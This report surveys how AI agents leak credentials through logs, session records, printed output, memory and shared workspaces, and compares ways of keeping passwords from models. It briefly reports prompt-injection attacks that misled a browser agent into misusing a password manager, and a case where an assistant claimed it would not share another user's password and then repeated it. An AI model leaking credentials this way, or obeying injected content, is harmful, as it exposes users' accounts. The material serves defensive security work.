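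Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how an organisation can collect records from Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending data about software activity to monitoring tools. Cowork sends no data this way until an administrator sets a destination. Current versions of the desktop app send prompts and tool inputs only if the administrator turns on "content capture", but some older versions send them by default. Even with content capture off, an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it.

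A credential can also enter the record without the agent typing it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed a computer's running programs. The list included the full command used to start one of them, which contained an API key. The agent's software added this output to the conversation, so the key went to the model provider and stayed in the conversation on later turns.

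Permission settings can store credentials too. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), the security company Lakera found that when a developer chose "allow always", Claude Code saved the whole command, including any credential in it, to a hidden file in the project. Developers who published the project without excluding that file also published the credential.

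### When someone asks what the agent did

People often read logs by asking the agent what it did. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to credentials when they do. Claw-like agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, run continuously on a user's computer and have lasting access to files, credentials and online services. A background program called the gateway handles their tool calls and logs each one, including the values the model supplied. The gateway masks recognised credentials in the text it shows the user, but not in the log file.

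An agent may reveal a password even when nobody has attacked it or asked for one. For example, someone investigating a fault may ask the agent to read the recent log and list the tool calls with their arguments. If the agent used a database password in one of those calls, its reply may include the password.

The researchers ran their 406-task benchmark, SafeClawArena, on three platforms with five models each, and planted fake credentials in the agent's files. A program searched nine places for those credentials, including the agent's replies, its outgoing messages, its stored memory and the gateway log. Attacks succeeded between 20.2% and 69.7% of the time, depending on the platform and model, but these rates cover all the tasks, including those that test malicious add-ons and prompt injection.

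The next table covers only the 146 tasks that tested whether credentials crossed a boundary they shouldn't. NemoClaw is a version of OpenClaw that runs the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts, and SeClaw is a version with more security features.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 64.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
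| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 4.8% | 17.1% |

SeClaw leaked much less than OpenClaw with the two GPT models but more with the other three. Niu and colleagues suggest this is partly because SeClaw makes agents send notifications through a tool call with a required message field, and some models put the credential in that field.

Only ten of the 146 tasks involved a request about the log, so these percentages don't show how often such requests expose a credential. For the log tasks, the researchers report a security score for some combinations of platform and model:

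score = 1 − Σ wₖxₖ,

where xₖ is 1 if credential k leaked and 0 if it didn't, and the weights wₖ reflect how much harm each credential could do and add up to 1. For example, if a task includes a database password with a weight of 0.73 and an application secret with a weight of 0.27, an agent that leaks only the password scores 0.27.

On SeClaw, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 on the log tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91. SeClaw records more of each session than the other platforms, so a model that doesn't remove credentials itself can repeat more of them. Niu and colleagues write that every combination lost most of its score on these tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's score on SeClaw contradicts this.

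The study gives good evidence that the log files contain unredacted arguments, because the researchers ran the real platforms. Its leakage rates are less certain, partly because the benchmark can count a credential as leaked when it appears in the gateway log, even if nobody reads the log. The researchers say that agents could not tell the fake credentials from real ones by their form, which is hard to believe because every fake began with "CANARY_". A model that recognised a test value might have been more likely to repeat it. The credentials were in project files, and none of the tasks described involved typing a password into a login page.

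### Secrets that pass between agents

Several agents can share a workspace, a folder with common files, notes and settings. In ten other tasks from Niu and colleagues, one agent reviewed a project's configuration for a legitimate reason and wrote the results, including credentials, into the shared files. A second agent read those files when it started and got the credentials, with no indication that they came from another task or user.

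An agent can pass secrets to its own later sessions in the same way. In 20 further tasks, a user asked the agent to investigate a problem and save the main findings to its memory. The agent could save credentials along with the findings, then repeat those credentials in a later conversation when the user asked for a reminder of the findings. If the library agent saved "Teal-Otter-58" in shared notes, every agent that loaded those notes would receive it, including agents that never visit the library's website.

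SeClaw keeps the contexts of different tasks more separate than OpenClaw does. Its average attack success rate was 14 percentage points lower on the shared-workspace tasks and 12 others in which credentials carried over from one task to the next. The comparison was between whole platforms, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

A model told to keep another user's secret may still reveal it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test of a coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.6, that had a previous user's password in its context. The assistant said it could not share credentials from another user's session, but then used the password as an example in the same reply while explaining a technical point. The password was invented, and one exchange can't show how often this happens.

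### Printed output that becomes part of the conversation

Developers often print a program's internal values while debugging. On a developer's own computer, this output may disappear when the terminal window closes, but agent software adds it to the conversation, where the model can read it and a transcript can preserve it.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in skills, add-on packages that combine written instructions for an agent with code it can run. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and used automatic searches to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times under ordinary conditions and three times with hostile instructions in the content it processed. They then reviewed the 1,427 skills that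 had behaved suspiciously.

Researchers found credential leaks in 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. They attributed the leaks to carelessness in 437 of the skills and to malice in 83.

Logged or printed output caused 1,007 issues, all in the careless skills. That is 59.0% of all 1,708 issues and 73.5% of the 1,371 issues in careless skills, the figure that Chen and colleagues emphasise. In one example, a skill for connecting to Google Workspace printed the user's access token and the refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens. Anyone who could question the agent afterwards might have been able to get both tokens.

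The researchers also report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials "during normal execution". This claim seems too strong. By their classification, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The study counted them because they leaked when they processed hostile instructions. So at most 283 skills leaked consistently in ordinary use. The study also covers only one marketplace, and its automatic code analysis was most thorough for Python and JavaScript.

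Some developers had written credentials directly into their skills' code. After the researchers reported the problem, credentials that developers had removed from the original projects remained in more than 50 independent copies. A developer in this position has to cancel the credential, because deleting it from the code doesn't stop anyone with a copy from using it.

### Cowork's records after the screenshots are gone

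The security company Pluto Security examined the files that Claude Cowork kept on a Mac in March 2026 to test whether deleting a session also removes its records. Cowork recorded each session in a file named `audit.jsonl`, which contained every tool call with its input and output, and the model's written reasoning. It saved screenshots as separate image files.

When the researchers deleted a session in the app, the app removed the screenshots but left some text records, including the logs of child agents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a task. These logs can also contain screenshots encoded as text, so an image may remain in a log after the app has deleted the image file.

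Another file, `main.log`, kept the user's messages from all sessions, including deleted ones. In the library example, the user gives the password in a message, so `main.log` could still contain "Teal-Otter-58" after the user deleted the session, even if the agent never typed it.

Anthropic now documents the session log in its guide to a separate edition of the desktop app for organisations that run Claude through another provider. According to the guide, the log contains the full, unencrypted text of prompts, tool inputs and results, which matches Pluto Security's main point. No setting turns the log off. By default, the app keeps a session until the user deletes it, but an administrator can set it to delete idle sessions automatically.

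The two accounts differ on deletion and access. Anthropic says the app deletes the log with its session. Pluto Security found logs left behind, but it tested the standard edition several months earlier, so both accounts may be correct. The guide doesn't establish whether the standard edition still leaves child agents' logs on the computer.

Pluto Security also reported that the log files' permissions allowed any local program to read them. In the edition that Anthropic's guide describes, other ordinary accounts on the computer can't open the folder containing the logs, but administrators can. This restriction protects the logs from those accounts even if the files' own permissions are loose, but it doesn't stop a malicious program that runs under the user's own account.

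Cowork has changed since Pluto Security's test. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), Cowork has by default run code in a protected environment on Anthropic's servers since July 2026, although existing desktop installations can still run that environment locally. Someone examining a laptop's files may therefore miss part of the record.

Organisations can also save a central copy of session transcripts that doesn't depend on the files on a member's laptop. In March, Anthropic's documentation said that its Compliance API, which organisations use to retrieve records of their members' activity, did not cover Cowork. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that the API now returns transcripts stored on a server, including the content of tool calls. For sessions on members' own computers, Anthropic captures these transcripts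 only while the organisation has the Compliance API turned on.

### Logs that anyone can read

Some agent logs are public from the start. GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers and, for public projects, displays their tasks and logs on a page anyone can visit. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected these records from 40,565 projects without requiring developers to opt in. The dataset covers May 2025 to September 2026 and contains 363,624 tasks, 635,886 sessions and about 75.6 million log entries.

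The logs include prompts, written reasoning and 28.5 million tool calls with their arguments and results. The studies of Claw-like agents and skills found credentials in these same kinds of record. The true number of public logs is probably higher, because the researchers looked only at projects that at least ten users had starred.

The size of the dataset shows how much log data is public, but Richards and colleagues did not measure how many of the logs contain credentials. The dataset also provides little evidence about website logins, because file operations and typed commands made up 77.3% of the tool calls, and browser use was one of several activities that together accounted for less than 3%. Each session ran in a new, isolated environment, which would not normally contain the developer's saved passwords.

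Other collections contain sessions that developers chose to share. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had turned on a tool that saves transcripts alongside the code. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which reuses some of these sessions to simulate how developers work with agents, warns that recorded sessions can contain credentials and private code. Its research team also collected sessions from volunteers and replaced the credentials in them before the sessions left the volunteers' computers.

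Searching published files for credentials would not catch every leak. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent can expose a secret in temporary output that is never saved to a file. The review also notes a lack of benchmarks that measure such leaks under realistic conditions.

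## Ways to keep credentials out of the record

Searching logs for passwords misses some copies, so several products try to stop the password from reaching the model or the log. They remove it at different points, and each method still leaves it visible to some observers.

### Stored credentials in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building business agents, including agents that operate websites and Windows programs. Microsoft's *Computer use* describes how an agent's builder can save its logins in advance. Each entry holds a username, a password and the website or program they belong to. The password is encrypted and stored either in Microsoft's storage or in Azure Key Vault, a service where customers keep secrets. When a sign-in prompt appears during a run, the agent's software uses the matching entry. This works on all websites and in most Windows programs, but may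 fail in games, command-line windows and remote desktops such as Citrix.

An agent can log in to a supplier's website every night with nobody present. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* states that the credentials for such logins are "never exposed to the AI model". This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the announcement gives no test results.

Even if the model never receives the password, Copilot Studio records the rest of the session. According to Microsoft's *Monitor computer use*, the default log includes a screenshot replay, the type, position and time of each action, and a list of the credentials the agent used. Administrators can exclude screenshots from the log, but the agent's transcripts keep their own screenshots regardless of this setting, so a recovery code that a website displays after login stays in the transcript. An agent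 that works through a chat also posts its reasoning and screenshots in the chat.

### What each observer still gets

There are four ways to avoid giving the model a password. The user can sign in while the agent waits. The model can use a placeholder that other software replaces with the real password. A password manager or a credential store like Microsoft's can fill in the form. Or the login can use a passkey or a short-lived token instead of a reusable password.

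The table applies these methods to the library login. It leaves out the network observer, who sees only encrypted traffic in every case.

| Observer | User signs in | Placeholder | Password manager or store | Passkey or short-lived token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching the screen | Dots, and the user's hands if nearby | Dots, or the password if the page displays it | Dots, or the password if the page displays it | No password |
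| The library's website | The password | The password | The password | A signature or token |
| Model provider | No password, unless the provider also runs the browser | The placeholder, and the password if a screenshot shows it | Often the account name and website | No password; possibly a token |
| Workplace monitor | The password, if it records the user's typing | The placeholder, and anything in the screenshots | The name of the login, and anything in the screenshots | The sign-in event; possibly a token |
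| Another user or agent on the same machine | The signed-in session, if they share the browser | The session, and possibly the password in the software's memory | The session, if they share the browser | The session, and any token stored in a readable file |

All four methods leave a signed-in session behind. The browser usually keeps it as a cookie, a piece of data that the website accepts in place of a new login. Someone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without learning the password, until the session ends.

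### The user signs in

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an early version of this method in a product OpenAI has since withdrawn. When a task needed a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take control of its browser. The software took no screenshots until the user handed control back, and the agent then continued from the signed-in page. A password still visible when the user handed control back could have appeared in the next screenshot.

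ChatGPT's current cloud browser runs on a remote computer and uses a separate sign-in form. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added the form on 25 August 2026, and that the cloud browser had not accepted credentials before then. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the process:

1. The agent reaches a supported login page and pauses.
2. A second model checks the request, and the place where the details will go, for signs of phishing.
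3. The user can check the website's address and a preview of the form, then enters the username, password and any security code.
4. The form sends these details straight to the remote browser, which signs in.
5. The agent continues in the signed-in session.

OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. The password still passes through a computer OpenAI provides, so the user has to trust the company. The session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the browser's data.

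When the user types the password to sign in, attacks such as the one on the MacBook's motion sensor become relevant again. Pasting the password avoids that. Somebody must also be available when the login page appears, so the method is a poor fit for the nightly jobs that Microsoft describes.

### Software replaces a placeholder

Browser Use gives its model only the names of the secrets the model may use. To log in to the library, the model would output a command to type the secret called "library_password", and the software would enter "Teal-Otter-58". The typing command in the action log would contain only the secret's name.

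Browser Use's *Sensitive data* explains how the software limits where a secret can go. A developer can tie the password to the library's domain. Before typing, the software checks the address of the part of the page that will receive the keystrokes, and it types nothing if it can't determine that address. For an authenticator app, the software keeps the underlying secret and enters only the current six-digit code.

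Browser Use also searches for the password in text on its way to the model, including error messages and the results of other tools, and replaces it with the name. It looks for common encodings of the password as well. Unlike a general scanner, it has the exact password to search for.

However, it does not redact screenshots. If the agent types the password into a field that doesn't mask it, or the page displays it later, the model receives it in the screenshot. Anyone watching the live view of a cloud session sees it too. Browser Use also warns that code written by the model can read the stored values, because the code runs in the same program that holds them. Documentation for an earlier version advised developers to turn off screenshots when handling secrets. This keeps passwords out of the images, but an agent that works mainly from pixels needs screenshots to operate.

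Anchor Browser, a cloud browser service, offers placeholders for agents that run on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its *Secret values* claims that the service never logs the values or exposes them to the model. A separate feature blurs password boxes and sensitive text on the page, which hides them in recordings and live views. According to Anchor Browser's *Sensitive Data Masking*, this feature is off by default, so a developer who uses placeholders may still record a password that a page displays.

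The research system PrivacyGuard checks every new screenshot before it leaves the device. If a value that the software has entered reappears, the software tries to remove it again. Yuan and Li note that placeholders also reveal information, because their type, position and repetition can help a reader reconstruct the hidden value. PrivacyGuard also lets the agent's own software decide whether a value may go to a particular website.

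### A password manager fills the form

Anthropic prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data itself when it works in a user's browser, and points users to the password manager 1Password for logins. (Its instructions for developers, by contrast, allow a password in the prompt.) 1Password describes a login in which the password never reaches Claude:

1. The user pairs the two desktop apps once. 1Password checks Claude's digital signature to confirm that the app comes from Anthropic.
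2. Claude asks for access to a website and can give a short reason.
3. The user sees the request in 1Password and approves a login, picks a different one or refuses.
4. The desktop app sends the chosen login, encrypted, to 1Password's browser extension.
5. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission happened.
6. If the submission fails, the extension clears the password from the page before Claude looks again.

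Claude receives the login's title, the username, the saved website addresses and a success or failure message. The extension fills a login only into a page that matches its saved website, and keeps the login for at most nine hours. The sixth step deals with a gap in the placeholder method. Without it, an agent would return after a failed login to a page that still held the password, where it could click "show password" or read the field.

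All of this comes from 1Password's description of its own product. The company acknowledges that a malicious program running under the user's account could interfere with the process, and that any script on the login page can read the password once the extension has filled it in.

Evidence from outside the company concerns a different product, Perplexity's Comet browser. The security company Zenity reports that malicious content could mislead Comet into misusing a password manager, leading to stolen credentials or a full account takeover. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in the password manager. It shows why a password manager has to restrict the agent as well as hide the password, though it doesn't show that 1Password's integration with Claude has the same weakness. 1Password removes its buttons and suggestions from any tab that Claude controls, so a misled agent can't click on them.

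Scripts on the login page are a problem for people as well as agents. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) cites a study of 100,000 popular websites that found trackers collecting passwords on at least 2–3% of the pages. To prevent this, Gautam, Yadav and colleagues modified the Firefox browser and the password manager Bitwarden. The password manager fills the password box with a random stand-in. When the user submits the form, the browser replaces the stand-in with the real password, but only if the box and the destination match the saved login.

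The design worked on 97% of the 573 websites with login forms that Gautam and colleagues tested. They did not test it with AI agents, but an agent that clicked "show password" would see only the random stand-in, and so would anyone who later opened a screenshot of the page. But ordinary browsers don't let a password manager make the replacement.

### Logins without a reusable password

With a passkey, the website stores a public key and the user's device keeps the matching private key. At each login, the website sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. Because the challenge changes each time, someone who finds an old signature in a log can't reuse it. Malicious scripts and browser extensions can still interfere with the login itself. Gautam and colleagues describe such attacks and built a protected channel between the website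 and the device to stop them. Websites need to change two or three lines of code to use it.

A passkey usually asks the user to confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN, which an unattended agent can't do. Agents that connect to online services without a login page more often use tokens. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that API keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that long-lived ones have caused many serious security incidents. A token that expires after an hour is soon useless to anyone who finds it in a log.

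A service can also keep the token away from the agent altogether. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a credential vault in which the agent names the connection it needs, such as GitHub. Software outside the agent's environment then adds the credential to the request, but only if the request is going to GitHub's address.

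The researchers ran 16 checks on the vault, and all gave the expected results. The agent's code could use a GitHub account without holding the credential, and the researchers did not find the credential in the files and settings they searched. It also did not appear in the responses from three test websites that return whatever they receive. A connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the credential in the wrong part of the request, but the failure did not expose the credential.

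Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and describe the test as small. They did not test browser tools, so the results are weak evidence about agents that log in through web pages. They also rated eight threats on a scale with a maximum of 25. They judged that the vault reduces the threat of a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but the threat of a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. An agent that can't see a credential can still do everything the credential allows. Microsoft similarly warns that anyone who uses a Copilot Studio agent shared with the default settings can act with its author's access on the machine it controls.

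Standards for agents' logins are at an early stage. In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on agent authentication. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the aim is to let agents sign in without holding users' raw credentials, and to let users see what the agents did and withdraw their access.

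### Why reviewers want full records

Someone checking an agent's work needs to know what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, the operations it requested with their parameters, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. Following this advice literally would put a typed password such as "Teal-Otter-58" in the log, because the text an agent types is a parameter of the typing operation.

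There are strong reasons to keep detailed records. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that makes an unexpected change. A replay can show whether the agent misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up. Records also help to detect attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends making them hard to alter, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. The paper also describes a complete log as a high-value target.

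By default, the cloud browser service Browserbase logs every session and records it on video, and it keeps the video for up to 30 days. The logs include input events and network requests, both of which could contain a password. Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents* claims that logins supplied through 1Password do not appear in its logs. But Browserbase tells developers to turn off both logging and recording for sessions that handle passwords.

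A customer who turns off recording can't watch a replay afterwards, and can't turn recording back on once the session has started. Browserbase's support staff will also have nothing to examine if something goes wrong, according to its *Zero Data Retention*. People can still watch the session in the live view as it happens. Amazon's cloud browser can instead save recordings to the customer's own storage, according to AWS's *Browser session recording*. The customer then controls who can open them, but also has to protect them.

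Keeping more data doesn't always help reviewers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a log can show that an agent sent a message but not who authorised the recipient. The paper recommends a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

Reviewers rarely need the password itself to check a login. A useful entry would record that the agent used the credential named "library_password" on the library's domain at 9:14, that the user had approved it and that the login succeeded. If the agent had entered the password on a fake page, the entry would show the wrong domain. Some products already keep records like this. Copilot Studio lists the credentials an agent used, and 1Password adds each approval to the login's history.

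Block's *web fillSecret* describes a command that enters a secret without logging it, and advises developers to use the ordinary typing command for everything else, because recordings are more useful when the values are visible. This division is sensible, but someone has to know in advance which values are secret, so it wouldn't cover a new API key that appears on a page while the agent is working.

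### Protecting the records that remain

Redaction works best before the software saves anything. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 coding-agent sessions from one developer and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 sessions and in 1,326 of the 102,233 records. Of those 1,326 records, 44 were prompts from the user, 654 were the agent's own messages, and 628 were inputs to its tools. Because the agent had repeated secrets and passed them into commands, asking users to be careful would not have kept later copies out of the record.

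Soei, a system by Khan and Kumar K S, removes sensitive content before saving its own record of a session. They found no matches for credentials in that record, but they searched for known credential patterns, so their counts may leave out ordinary passwords. Soei kept credentials out mostly by omitting all messages, prompts, commands and results. It saves a list of events, linked so that later changes are detectable. The list can show that an edit succeeded, but not what the agent was told.

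Redaction can be permanent or reversible. Datadog's *Privacy options* describes both in the company's monitoring tools. Masking in session replays is permanent, while another tool hides sensitive values in logs but lets users with a special permission see the originals. Reversible masking lets an investigator recover a hidden value if needed, but the secret remains in storage.

Restricting access limits who can open the record but leaves its contents complete. Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* states that only an agent's owner can open its saved screenshots and messages. This protection is weaker if the agent also posts screenshots in a chat or someone exports the log. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends auditing who opens logs and dashboards, and continuously measuring how much sensitive data redaction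 catches.

Retention limits vary widely. Copilot Studio keeps its detailed log for seven days by default, but administrators can extend this to almost 64 years or keep the log forever. OpenAI kept screenshots from the now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent until the user deleted the chat. Removing them from its systems could then take up to 90 days, according to its help page.

A short retention limit protects one-off secrets better than passwords in regular use. If an agent logs in to the library every day and each log contains the password, keeping logs for seven days instead of thirty leaves about seven copies instead of thirty, but anyone who opens the newest log still gets a working password. Deleting old logs removes the risk only after the agent stops using the password or the software stops logging it.

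If someone may have copied a credential, the remedy is to replace it. Chen and colleagues judged 89.6% of the credentials that agent skills leaked to be immediately exploitable. The user may also need to end existing sessions, because a stolen cookie sometimes keeps working after a password change. Replacing the credential doesn't hinder oversight, since reviewers can keep the old log and the password in it no longer works. But replacement depends on someone noticing the exposure, and an attacker may use the credential before then.
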